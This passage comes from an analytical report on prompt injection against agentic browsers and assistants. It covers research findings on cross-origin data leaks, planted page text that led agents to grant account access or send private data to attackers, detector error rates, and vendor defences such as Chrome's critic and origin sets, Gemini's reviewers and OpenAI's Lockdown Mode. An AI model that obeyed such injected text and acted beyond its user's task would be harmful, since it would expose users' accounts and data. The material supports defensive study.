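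In four of the seven browsers (Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet), the agent could both read frames from other origins and act on pages, which met the preconditions for a cross-origin attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft only on Atlas, where a page took content from a frame and a frame took content from the page around it. The agents in Chrome, Claude for Chrome, and Comet refused the researchers' simple injected instructions, and the researchers did not set out to write better ones.

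Roesner and Kohlbrenner had a further concern about Claude for Chrome. Because it is a browser extension that can run its own scripts inside any page or frame, an attacker who got an injection past the model could do more with it. They got the agent to run such a script by asking it to, but they did not have a working injection.

Agents that remember earlier chats can also mix up what they learned from different sites. Comet, for example, combined facts from several unrelated test pages into one answer. A phishing site with a false telephone number for the user's bank might exploit this without an injection. The agent could recognise the site as a fake at the time and still repeat the number weeks later, when its memory no longer shows where the number came from.

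The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. They say Brave, Google and Microsoft responded thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete injection attack, and Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, did not reply. The paper lists Perplexity among the companies that had not replied, but according to a later University of Washington news article, Perplexity declined the report. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) had described similar flaws in January without naming products, because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The security firm's main recommendation was to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

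Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the university's study, and Microsoft's browser was among the safer ones tested. But the researchers have released their test sites, so others can check the results. The safer browsers did less for their users. Firefox was the least risky and had the most limited agent.

### Leaks with and without an attacker

The failure to find a working injection for Comet turned out to be weak evidence that it was safe. Wang, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark in which an agent first did a task involving private information on an imitation of a site such as a bank or pharmacy. The agent then did an ordinary task on an imitation of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where an attacker had planted text. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted into the second page.

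Across all fifty pairings of sites, Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs and Comet, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 92. The planted text was handwritten and did not adapt to the browser's responses. The totals are more informative than any single pairing, since each pairing had only three runs. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on the imitation Google Forms and 12 of 30 on the imitation GitHub. An attacker can own a whole form but can only post on someone else's GitHub page, and typing personal details into a form also looks less odd than posting them on GitHub.

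Some leaks happened without an attacker. In one test, a page contained a frame from another site, and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the page in one of its text boxes. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, copied the framed site's private data into the box every time. It leaked nothing when it visited two clean pages one after the other, so the problem came from the agent treating everything on the screen as one document.

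An agent can also take actions on one site because of text on another. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), a note on a page led agents to give a third party access to the user's account, or to register an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The user's task authorised neither action, but the agents completed the action in all 73 undefended runs. When Hossen told one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise a grant, it still approved access in 7 of 10 attacks.

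A check at the receiving service worked much better. Before the agent started, Hossen gave the service a record of what the user's task authorised, including the specific client and account or the specific address. The service rejected all 70 attack requests the agents sent, and it accepted the request in all 73 runs where the task had specified it. Hossen ran the tests on his own server, which didn't require a second proof of identity, so the result without the check may overstate the danger on real sites. The defence also depends on websites agreeing to receive a description of the user's task, which a browser maker can't arrange alone.

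### Chrome's critic, origin sets and detector

Google had announced its own design for Chrome in December 2025, shortly before the university's tests. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) assumes that attackers can fool the planner, the model that reads pages and proposes the next action. Google trains the planner on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that directs the model to put user and system instructions ahead of anything on the page. Parker still describes the planner as inherently vulnerable, so the other layers have to work even when an attack on it succeeds.

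Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt. The planner reads a shop's page, including its customer reviews, and proposes a click. Before the browser carries it out, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic decides whether the click serves the user's goal. The critic sees only metadata about the proposed action, not the page's unfiltered text, so an instruction hidden in a review can't reach it directly. If a review leads the planner to propose opening the user's mail, which has nothing to do with buying a shirt, the critic should veto the action and send feedback so the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

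Because the critic is isolated from web pages, it can't check the claims on them. A false review might lead the planner to choose a shirt from a fraudulent seller, and the critic could miss this because adding a shirt to the basket is the kind of action the user asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's fraudulent refund request would pose the same difficulty, because processing refunds may be the agent's job. Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic directly. An attacker who controls the planner may still have some influence over the metadata, since the planner chooses the details of the action.

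Chrome's second layer limits which origins the agent can access. For each task, a gating function sorts the relevant origins into read-only ones, where the agent may read pages, and read-writable ones, where it may also click and type. If a frame comes from an origin in neither set, the browser doesn't pass its content to the model, so a hostile ad on the shop's page would never reach the planner. The planner can propose new origins, but they must be approved by the gating function, which, like the critic, is not exposed to untrusted web content.

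A web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site, so just opening a link may leak that data. Chrome therefore applies a deterministic rule that lets the agent open an address the model wrote only if the address is already known and public.

If the sets are right, an agent that goes wrong while buying a shirt can't reach the user's bank. The sets offer less protection when a task requires both a private site and a public one. Asking the agent to take dates from the user's mail and post them in a forum makes both sites relevant, and a hostile forum post could contain instructions to share more than the dates. The layer also depends on a model's judgment of relevance. Roesner and Kohlbrenner question how Chrome determines relevance and whether malicious input could influence the decision.

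Parker also said that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Chrome's agent reading frames from other origins a few weeks later, though they could not see inside the browser to confirm it. In August, Berschadski (2026) described the critic and the limit on origins to business customers in much the same terms in *Future Mode Part 2*, but did not make clear whether Chrome now enforces both sets. Businesses can add rules that stop sensitive data from leaving, and an agent can't export data that the employee using it isn't allowed to export.

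Wang, Chen and colleagues propose tracking data instead of restricting where the agent can go. Their addition to BrowserOS labels each piece of text with its origin and keeps the label on anything the agent derives from that text, such as a summary. When the agent is about to write text into a page from another origin, the browser stops and asks the user. This catches the mail-to-forum leak that origin sets could allow.

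The addition cut leaks in the benchmark to zero and lengthened tasks by 2% to 6%. But the benchmark counts any transfer the user approves as legitimate, so it does not test whether people would approve a bad one. The agent itself must also identify which pages a summary drew on. Stronger models did this accurately, but an attack on this labelling step caused a few leaks.

Chrome's third layer is a detector that runs alongside the planner, scans every page for injected instructions, and blocks actions based on text it has flagged. It is most useful on sites the agent is allowed to use, where the origin sets would let through an attack such as one in a shop's reviews. Parker concedes that the detector can't flag everything that might influence the model.

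Google has not published the detector's error rates. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested five other detectors on pages with and without injected text, and none had both a low false-negative rate and a low false-positive rate. The ranges below cover the five kinds of site in the benchmark.

| Detector | Injected pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
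| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

Among the detectors that missed almost no attacks, the lowest false-positive rate on any kind of site was 6%. Even at that rate, if one page in a thousand were hostile, a detector that caught every attack would raise about sixty false alarms for each attack. A developer would probably have to make it less sensitive, and it would then miss more attacks. Google's detector may do much better, but the company hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell.

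### Mail and documents in Workspace

Origin limits do little to protect a mail assistant, because a stranger's message and a bank statement have the same origin. Google's defences for Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs, therefore focus on the text itself, the links in the agent's answer and the order in which the agent uses its tools.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes what happens when a user asks Gemini about mail or files. Classifiers, which are models Google trained on real attacks, first check the retrieved content for malicious instructions. If they flag some of it, Gemini leaves that part out and answers from the rest. If they flag everything, Gemini gives no answer. In both cases it shows a warning, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*.

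Google then places security instructions around the remaining text, reminding the model to carry out the user's task and ignore any commands in the content. These instructions add little overhead, but they work only if the model follows them. Hossen gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an instruction with the same purpose, and most attacks still worked. With the same instruction, only 1 attack in 10 worked on a version of the test pages that labelled the parties and used standard authorisation terms. A developer who had tested only on those clearer pages would have greatly overestimated the instruction's effectiveness.

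Gemini doesn't display images from outside servers in its answers. Displaying such an image means requesting it from the server, and the address in the request can contain private data. An attacker who gets the model to include the image can therefore receive the data without the user clicking anything. Blocking external images prevents this leak, however the attacker got the model to include them. Google says this protects Gemini from EchoLeak, a known attack of this type.

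Links are harder to handle because users need many of them. Google checks each one against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces bad links with the words "suspicious link removed". Such a check can miss a site that an attacker has just set up. It can also miss a reputable site that lets anyone store data, which is the kind of site the Claude Cowork leak went through.

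Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also describes rules on chaining tools, which a central policy engine enforces. Two tool calls that are harmless alone can do damage in sequence. For example, an agent could read a confidential file and then quote it in a calendar invitation to an outsider. Gavish doesn't list the rules, but one might require the user's approval for any outgoing message once Gemini has read text from an unknown sender. This would pause an attack however well written it was, but it would also interrupt everyone who uses Gemini to answer mail from strangers.

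The policy engine also lets Google staff quickly block a newly discovered attack by changing settings, such as adding a pattern that matches its wording, while Google retrains its classifiers, which takes longer. Such a pattern stops copies of the attack but not a thorough rewrite, so Google uses a program called Simula to generate variants of each new attack. Google trains the classifiers on some variants and tests them on the rest.

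Google measures each improvement by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other programs with and without the defence. Gavish reports that further training has made attacks on Gemini less successful without making it less efficient at routine work, but gives no success rates. Even with those rates, a test on variants of catalogued attacks would mainly measure how well the defences generalise from attacks Google already knows about.

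### An electricity bill in Gemini

By November 2026, Gemini could browse, run code and work across a user's files in one task. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a user who asks Gemini to find out why an electricity bill came to $389, using the utility's website and old statements in the user's email.

Gemini starts a browser and a code workspace in Agent Compute Engine, a set of small virtual machines in Google's cloud that the hardware keeps separate from one another. If one of the downloaded statements is malicious, it can do damage only there, not on the user's computer. The isolation doesn't cover the user's accounts, though, and Gemini still has access to the mailbox. At the utility's sign-in page, Gemini hands the browser to the user, and once the user has signed in, Gemini has access to that account too.

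Gemini then reads the bills and some pages about electricity rates. In Google's example, a message disguised as a promotion contains hidden instructions to collect details from other emails and send them to an outside link. Classifiers scan the message before the planner receives it. If they miss the instructions, checks at the model level look for signs of injection and encourage Gemini to treat the message as information. If those also fail, fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send data to. These rules can stop the leak even if the attack goes undetected. How much they stop depends on how many addresses they allow, which Google hasn't disclosed.

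Next, Gemini writes scripts to extract the figures from the statements and compare hourly use with peak prices. An automated reviewer called Policy Guardian inspects each command, script and file change before it takes effect. Fixed rules allow routine operations, and a language model checks ambiguous or riskier ones against the user's request and the session history. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user about it, or send the planner feedback so that it tries something safer. It blocks destructive commands and access to sensitive system files.

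Policy Guardian defends against an agent's mistakes as much as against attackers. When a step fails, an agent may try a shortcut, such as a command that affects far more files than it needs to, and the review can catch this. The fixed rules are the weak point, because the model never reviews actions they class as routine. A harmless-looking script that misreads a statement would also pass, and the user would get a wrong explanation of the bill.

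In Google's example, the scripts work, and Gemini finds that the heat pump has been starting around 4 p.m., when electricity is most expensive. It can summarise this, compare other rate plans and draft a message to the utility without interrupting the user. Sending the message or switching plans would change something in the outside world, so those actions go to a second automated reviewer, the Action Safety Agent.

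The Action Safety Agent reviews the task as a whole early on and blocks abuse such as spam or bulk purchasing, where the user may be exploiting the agent. Immediately before any action that would change something on a website or in a connected program, it compares the exact details of the action with the user's original request and the steps so far. It asks for confirmation of high-impact actions, even when the user has given standing permission for the site. If the draft to the utility included a password reset code from another email, the comparison could show that the code had nothing to do with the bill.

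Chrome's critic might not receive enough context to catch that. Google gives Gemini's reviewers more context than the critic gets, which could also expose them to more hostile text. If the session history includes the disguised promotion, whoever wrote the promotion can try to influence the reviewer as well as the planner. Google doesn't explain how much untrusted text the reviewers receive or how it prepares that text for them.

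### What Google and outsiders have tested

These descriptions of Chrome, Workspace and Gemini all come from Google. The company says its security teams attacked Gemini before launch with injections in documents, emails and web pages, and turned their findings into tests that run continuously. It has published no false-negative or false-positive rates for the critic, the origin sets, Policy Guardian or the Action Safety Agent. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of Chrome's agent protections, which can reveal individual flaws but doesn't measure how often the protections fail.

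There appears to be no published independent test of the November design. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome nine months earlier, and their simple injection failed. Callahan reports on the news site Forkast that security researchers at Zenity Labs claimed in August 2026 to have compromised five agentic browsers, including Gemini, with text on a page that the agent merely visited. If the claim is accurate, an attack could succeed at that time, but the claim doesn't establish how often. Google may have changed the product since.

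Google has been more open about reviewers of this kind in a product for businesses. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a preview feature in which a language model compares each tool call with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. In Google's example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased results only to company addresses. The reviewer allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts, the reviewer blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

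Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, warned that the verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. She advised companies to run the feature without enforcement first and to keep their other controls. The reviewer also needs the facts a rule depends on. For example, it can't reliably apply a rule that expires on the date of the earnings release unless it has that date. The reviewer doesn't evaluate responses that the model streams piece by piece, so a company that relies on it has to check how its agent delivers responses.

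## What can warnings, labels and notices do for users?

When Gemini leaves a suspicious email out of a summary, it shows the user a warning that requires no decision. Messages like this take little effort and never hold up the work. Whether they protect anyone depends on what users can still do with the information when the message appears.

Users see a label beside the switch that turns on an agent feature before they have exposed anything. They can leave the feature off, disconnect private accounts before using it, or limit the sites it contacts. But nobody knows yet which pages and emails the agent will read, so the label can only describe a general risk.

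A log records each step as the agent takes it. Someone watching the log can stop the agent when it opens an unexpected site, and someone who reads it later can see what the agent sent and where, then change a password or warn a colleague. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) staged an attack in which a mail assistant sent private information to an attacker and deleted the evidence. The mailbox would look normal afterwards, but a log kept by the software that runs the agent's tools would still show both actions.

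People tend to skip such logs, as Dziemian and colleagues noted. A participant in Li and colleagues' study said, "I only checked the first few things if they matched". Someone who does this would miss an attack late in a long task. Company administrators may have more reason to look. OpenAI gives them records of which apps employees used and what data they shared, and an administrator could spot the same odd destination in several people's sessions.

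A notice that appears after the product has blocked something can show the user that an answer is incomplete and perhaps make them more careful next time, but it can't help them prevent that attack.

### Gemini's two notices

Google tells Workspace administrators that Gemini shows the message "A security risk was identified and blocked" if every email or document the user referred to is suspicious, or if the conversation contains an attempted prompt injection. If only some of the emails or documents are suspicious, Gemini shows "Some content was excluded for security reasons".

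The notice about excluded content gives the user more to act on. Suppose someone asks Gemini whether any email is urgent, and a classifier wrongly flags a real message about a contract deadline. The summary will omit the deadline, but the notice at least tells the user that the summary is incomplete, so they can check the inbox. Because the notice doesn't identify the message, a user with a busy inbox would have to compare the summary with everything that arrived. Naming the message would save that work, but it would also lead some people to open a hostile email. Instructions hidden for an agent can't hijack a human reader, but the same email may contain an ordinary phishing link.

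Google explained in 2025 that it tells users about blocked attacks so that they can watch out for similar ones. Its example shows a yellow banner in place of a file summary, with a "Learn more" link to a help article. But the two messages don't describe the attack, so they do little to help users recognise similar ones.

The advice that comes with the notices is also general. Google tells Gemini users to be careful with content from people they don't know, heed Gmail's warnings, avoid links from untrustworthy sources, and treat shared Gemini chats and apps from unknown providers with caution. This is mostly sound advice against phishing, but it helps less against text that an attacker has hidden from human readers. Google also asks users to send feedback if they think Gemini has made a mistake. This may be the most useful thing they can do, because the owner of a mailbox often knows that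 a message was genuine when a classifier couldn't determine this.

### When no notice appears

Both notices depend on detection. If the classifiers miss an attack, Gemini shows the user the same screen as if there had been no attack.

The absence of a notice is still some evidence that a message is safe, and how much depends on the detector's false-negative rate. If a share *a* of messages is hostile and the detector misses a share *m* of those, the chance that a message without a notice is hostile is roughly *m* × *a*, provided hostile messages and false alarms are both rare. With 1 hostile message in 1,000 and a false-negative rate of 20%, about 1 in 5,000 messages without a notice is hostile. With a false-negative rate of 60%, it is about 1 in 1,700, not much better than having no detector. Google's explanations of the notices don't give the rate, so users can't tell how much safer a message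 without a notice is.

An average is also the wrong guide to a determined attacker, who can rewrite a message until it gets through. The lack of a notice is no evidence that such a message is safe. But a user who has seen Gemini catch a few attacks could easily conclude that it always warns them when something is wrong.

Some warning tools also tell users when they find no problems. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a browser extension that checks chatbot conversations for problems such as overconfidence and flattery. A small box beneath each reply lists the problems found or states that there are none. If an attack detector used the same kind of box, it would falsely reassure users whenever it missed an attack.

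### OpenAI's labels and Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Elevated Risk labels, which inform users of a danger, and Lockdown Mode, which removes much of it. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the labels as a consistent way to mark a short list of features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex. These features connect the agent to a network and bring risks that the industry hasn't fully solved. The most common is prompt injection, according to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*. The label shows an exclamation mark inside a shield, often with a "Learn more" link.

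OpenAI gives the example of internet access in Codex, which a developer can turn on so that Codex can look up documentation. The settings screen shows the label with an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. On the same screen, the developer can restrict Codex to a list of domains and to certain kinds of web request, so a developer who takes the warning seriously can choose something between full access and none.

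OpenAI says it will remove a label once its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use, but it hasn't said how low the risk has to be. Users may take a label's removal as a sign of safety, and outsiders will have no published threshold for checking whether the removal was justified.

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that limits or switches off features an attacker could use to get data out of ChatGPT. The table is based on OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

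| Capability | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT may not fetch or display them |
| Deep research (long reports from many sources) | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
| Files for data analysis | Only files the user uploads |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
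| Apps in workspaces that a company manages | The administrator decides |

Suppose an uploaded file contains hidden instructions telling ChatGPT to put a client's name and account number into a web address and open it. In ordinary browsing, the request could carry those details to the attacker's server. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can only look for a stored copy of the page inside OpenAI's own network, so the attacker receives nothing even if the model follows the instructions.

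Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, welcomed Lockdown Mode. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out, and the mode limits the last of these. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls it "a band-aid, not a fix". Both views are fair, because the mode makes data theft much harder but doesn't keep hostile text away from the model. OpenAI warns that an instruction in a file or a stored page can still make an answer wrong. Such an instruction might also get ChatGPT to recommend switching the mode off.

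OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode only to organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. In June it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Availability still depends on the account, the product and any administrator's settings. OpenAI says the mode is meant for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations, and that most users don't need it.

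According to OpenAI, some leaks remain possible through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features, and undiscovered techniques. People with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient but removes the protection from that chat.

Apps are the hardest part to control in a managed workspace, because the mode doesn't switch them all off. OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. If an agent writes to a page that outsiders can read, an attacker could collect stolen data there without the agent contacting the attacker's server. Writing somewhere that only trusted colleagues can see is safer. Reading from a trusted app doesn't send data out this way, but it can give the agent secrets that then leak by another route.

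The labels and Lockdown Mode also cover different products. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, so a developer worried about Codex has the label and the controls beside it, but no equivalent mode. In ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode turns agent mode off to protect people from attacks on it. Someone who wants an agent to book a trip on live websites can't use Lockdown Mode for that task and has to rely on OpenAI's other safeguards and their own caution.

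For tasks that don't need the features Lockdown Mode disables, turning them off has a clear advantage over labeling them as risky. A label works only if the user notices it, understands it and acts on it. Lockdown Mode requires one decision and then works just as well when the user is tired or in a hurry.

### What browser warnings achieved

The best evidence on how people respond to security warnings comes from web browsers and predates AI agents. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often users who saw a warning in Firefox or Chrome clicked through to the site instead of leaving. It covered more than 25 million warnings, using data from people who had agreed to share usage statistics with Mozilla or Google.

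| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may install harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These results were better than many security experts expected. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that users ignore warnings almost automatically, but five of the six warnings turned most people away. The warnings filled the whole page and interrupted the user. Passive warnings had done much worse. In an earlier experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, simulated phishing fooled 90% of people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting one and none who saw Firefox's.

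Chrome's SSL warning was the exception, probably for several reasons. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when it couldn't verify them, so its figure excludes cases where users might have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. The Firefox figure also comes from a much smaller group of people using a test version.

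False alarms were also common among SSL warnings, because a badly configured server could trigger one on a legitimate site. The malware and phishing warnings came from a list of known dangerous sites with very few errors. Among Chrome's SSL errors, users clicked through the most frequent type 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and did so faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue.

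Requiring extra clicks and offering explanations in browser warnings made less difference than designers had hoped. Chrome users had to click twice to bypass a malware or phishing warning, yet they did so more often than Firefox users, who had to click only once. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly, in *Tuning out security warnings*. They combined brain imaging and eye tracking with a three-week field experiment in which people saw warnings about the permissions that apps requested. Adherence fell substantially over the three weeks, but much less for warnings whose appearance kept changing. A Fox School of Business article about the research, also titled *Tuning out security warnings*, reports that nearly 80% of people who saw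 changing warnings were still behaving safely at the end, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design each time.

Some of this probably applies to agents. A small label that looks the same everywhere is easy to recognise, but people can easily stop noticing it. Few people are likely to open the "Learn more" links that Google and OpenAI use. Frequent false alarms would make Gemini's notices less effective too. A notice that needs no answer doesn't add to approval fatigue, but people can still learn to ignore it.

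The low click-through rates for malware and phishing warnings are harder to generalize to labels and notices. Those warnings appeared just before the danger, concerned one site and offered an obvious safe choice, which was to leave. A user's reason for wanting a feature can outweigh the label on it. Gemini's notices offer no dangerous choice, so they are closer to the error page that browsers show when an attack is certain, which users can't bypass.

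Injection detectors also raise far more false alarms than a list of known malware sites. If a browser agent interrupted its users at every alarm, many would probably click through the warnings, as Chrome users did with its SSL warning.

### Tests with agents and chatbots

Li and colleagues came closest to testing warnings in an agent product. They recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. An agent that the researchers had compromised helped with each task. Each participant saw one type of warning: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. The alert stayed until the participant acknowledged it.

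The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. Participants answered "yes" or "unsure" 8.6% of the time with the opening notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Only 24% had noticed the opening notice. The order fits the browser research, but even the best result is poor, because participants interrupted by an alert about suspicious output still reported nothing unusual three times out of four.

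The alert helped most when the work was easy to check. The rate rose from 6.3% with the opening notice to 40% with the alert for cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and make the problem quick to verify. This is plausible, since a person can judge a letter by reading it but may have to repeat the search to check a fare. The figures are uncertain, though. Based on the group sizes in the paper's results, about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people.

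The warnings may also have reassured people who had just been deceived. Participants who missed an attack often reported more trust in agents afterwards, and the increase tended to be larger in the reminder and alert groups. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues cite the alert group's high pleasantness ratings to argue that users welcome such interruptions, but the high score, 4.59, came from people who had missed the attack. Those who noticed something wrong rated the experience 3.96.

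The study can't show whether any of the warnings is better than none, because every participant saw one. It also describes three groups of about 100 people in its method but reports one group of 183 and two of 60 in its results, without explaining the difference. It measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they did anything about it.

The participants in Li and colleagues' study also had nothing of their own to lose, which can make people careless. In a 2007 browser study that Akhawe and Felt describe, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Users of real agents may therefore be more careful than Li and colleagues' results suggest.

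Elangovan and colleagues had 45 frequent chatbot users run an extension during their own conversations for two weeks. It sent each exchange to a second language model for review. Nearly all the users reported becoming more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. Some did report a change, including one who stopped putting so much emotion into prompts after seeing how often the chatbot flattered them. The study covered ordinary chatbot failings, not attacks or agents acting on users' accounts.

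No published experiment appears to measure whether Gemini's notices or OpenAI's labels change what users do. OpenAI could test this by showing the label to a random half of Codex users and comparing how many in each half turn on internet access and how many domains they allow. Google could check whether people who see the notice about excluded content then open the messages that Gemini skipped.

### Do warnings shift the blame to users?

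One objection to warnings is that they mainly protect the company that issues them. OpenAI's terms for labelled features give this some support. OpenAI offers them outside its standard representations and warranties, and says users should turn them on only if they understand and are comfortable with the additional risks. Users who accept agree to these risks without learning how large they are, while OpenAI knows much more about how often its safeguards fail. If most users overlook the label, as most of Li and colleagues' participants overlooked the opening notice, the company can still say it gave a warning even though the label informed hardly anyone.

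Li and colleagues also argue that teaching people about risks isn't enough. Participants rated the attack on a medical task as the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed something wrong only 7.3% of the time. However, they gave the ratings after finishing the tasks, which weakens this evidence because they may not have understood the danger while they were working.

The case for disclosure is that hiding a risk doesn't make it smaller, and that users differ in ways the developer can't see. Giving an agent internet access may be reasonable for someone comparing recipes but reckless for a lawyer with client files open. A label lets the lawyer decline the feature, gives the lawyer's firm a reason to forbid it, and gives outsiders a public list of risks that OpenAI itself considers unsolved. The browser results show that warnings can protect people when the danger is specific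 and leaving is easy.

However, the label and the legal terms are separate decisions, so OpenAI could keep the label and still offer its usual warranties. The benefits of telling users about a risk don't justify making them bear the losses when something goes wrong.

The objection is most convincing when a company warns about a danger it could have removed with little loss to users. If Google had put a warning label on outside images in Gemini instead of blocking them, users would have faced a problem they were badly placed to solve. Internet access for a coding agent is a harder case because developers need it. A warning is reasonable there, especially alongside a control that lets the developer allow access only to a documentation site.

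## When should an agent ask for confirmation, and what should the request show?

A confirmation request holds an action until the user answers, so unlike a label or a log, it can prevent harm. But it takes the user's time, and it protects only users who can tell from the request that something is wrong. Developers have to decide which actions justify a request and how to handle the rest.

### Five ways to treat an action

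An agent can run an action without asking, run it under a standing permission from the user, or ask each time. It can also hand control to the user to perform the action, or refuse to act even if the user approves.

| Treatment | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run without asking | Nothing | Gemini compares electricity rate plans |
| Run under a standing permission | Approves a class of actions in advance | A user sets a calendar tool to "always allow" |
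| Ask each time | Approves or refuses one action | Claude Duet, a personal agent, is about to make a payment |
| Hand over control | Performs the step | Gemini reaches a sign-in page |
| Refuse even with approval | Does it without the agent, or not at all | A user tells Claude Duet to sell shares |

Users can make some of these choices themselves. In Anthropic's web and desktop apps for Claude, they can set individual actions to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Someone might always let Claude read a calendar but want to approve every invitation it sends.

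A standing permission saves the most effort when an agent repeats a harmless action, but the user grants it before knowing the details of each action. Permission to post on a site covers a message containing the user's bank details as well as a birthday greeting. Some products therefore make exceptions, as Gemini does for high-impact actions. Claude Code requires manual approval for suspicious commands even if the user has allowed them before, according to Anthropic's *How we approach security*.

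### What Claude Duet asks about

Anthropic (2026) released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October. Duet monitors a user's mail, calendar and other connected apps, and keeps working on a cloud computer while the user is away. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* sets out Duet's approval rules. Duet asks before it sends a potentially sensitive message, makes a payment or deletes information. Each payment and each new account needs its own approval. Duet won't access someone else's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves. The same rules apply to routines it runs in the background.

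A separate automated check compares each action with what the user intended. The Indian Express's *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that actions outside the categories above go to a classifier that Claude Code also uses, so the user doesn't have to approve them.

Anthropic's descriptions of Duet differ on which messages require confirmation. At launch, the company said Duet was designed to ask "before it sends a message" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet*, 2026). Its later description mentions only potentially sensitive messages. If the later description is right, a model or program has to decide which messages are sensitive, and any sensitive message it misses goes out before the user sees it.

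Anthropic also instructs Duet never to share credentials, full card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even when the user asks. Sharing health or financial details requires explicit consent, but the user's original instruction can supply it, so a user who tells Duet to send test results to a doctor doesn't have to agree again. An attacker might obtain this kind of consent by persuading the user to paste in a prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. The ban on sharing credentials is more useful against that attack because it applies whatever the user has said, though Anthropic acknowledges that its checks may miss sensitive information.

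A rule that an agent must ask before making a payment can leave unclear whether refunds count. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* reports that a business owner approves each purchase before Duet pays with a virtual card. The article mentions no approval step for refunds, which Duet can also issue and which also send money out of the business. An attacker who couldn't get Duet to make a purchase might try to get it to issue a refund instead.

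### Confirmation and takeover in Chrome and Gemini

Chrome's agent has three triggers for confirmation, according to Parker. The browser checks a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and asks before the agent opens one. It also asks before signing in to a site with Google Password Manager. The agent "will try to" pause before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, and either get permission or have the user complete the step.

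The list of sites gives the same result however persuasive a page is, but it can't include every clinic and credit union. The trigger for consequential actions can cover unlisted sites, but only if the action is recognised as consequential, and Parker's wording implies that this will sometimes fail.

In Google's example of a takeover, the agent puts T-shirts in a shopping basket, stops at the payment page and shows a "Take over task" button. The user then sees the real items and total on the shop's own page, not just the agent's description of them. Even an attacker who controls the agent needs the user to complete the purchase. The user still has to check the page, because the agent may have chosen the wrong shirt or entered the wrong address.

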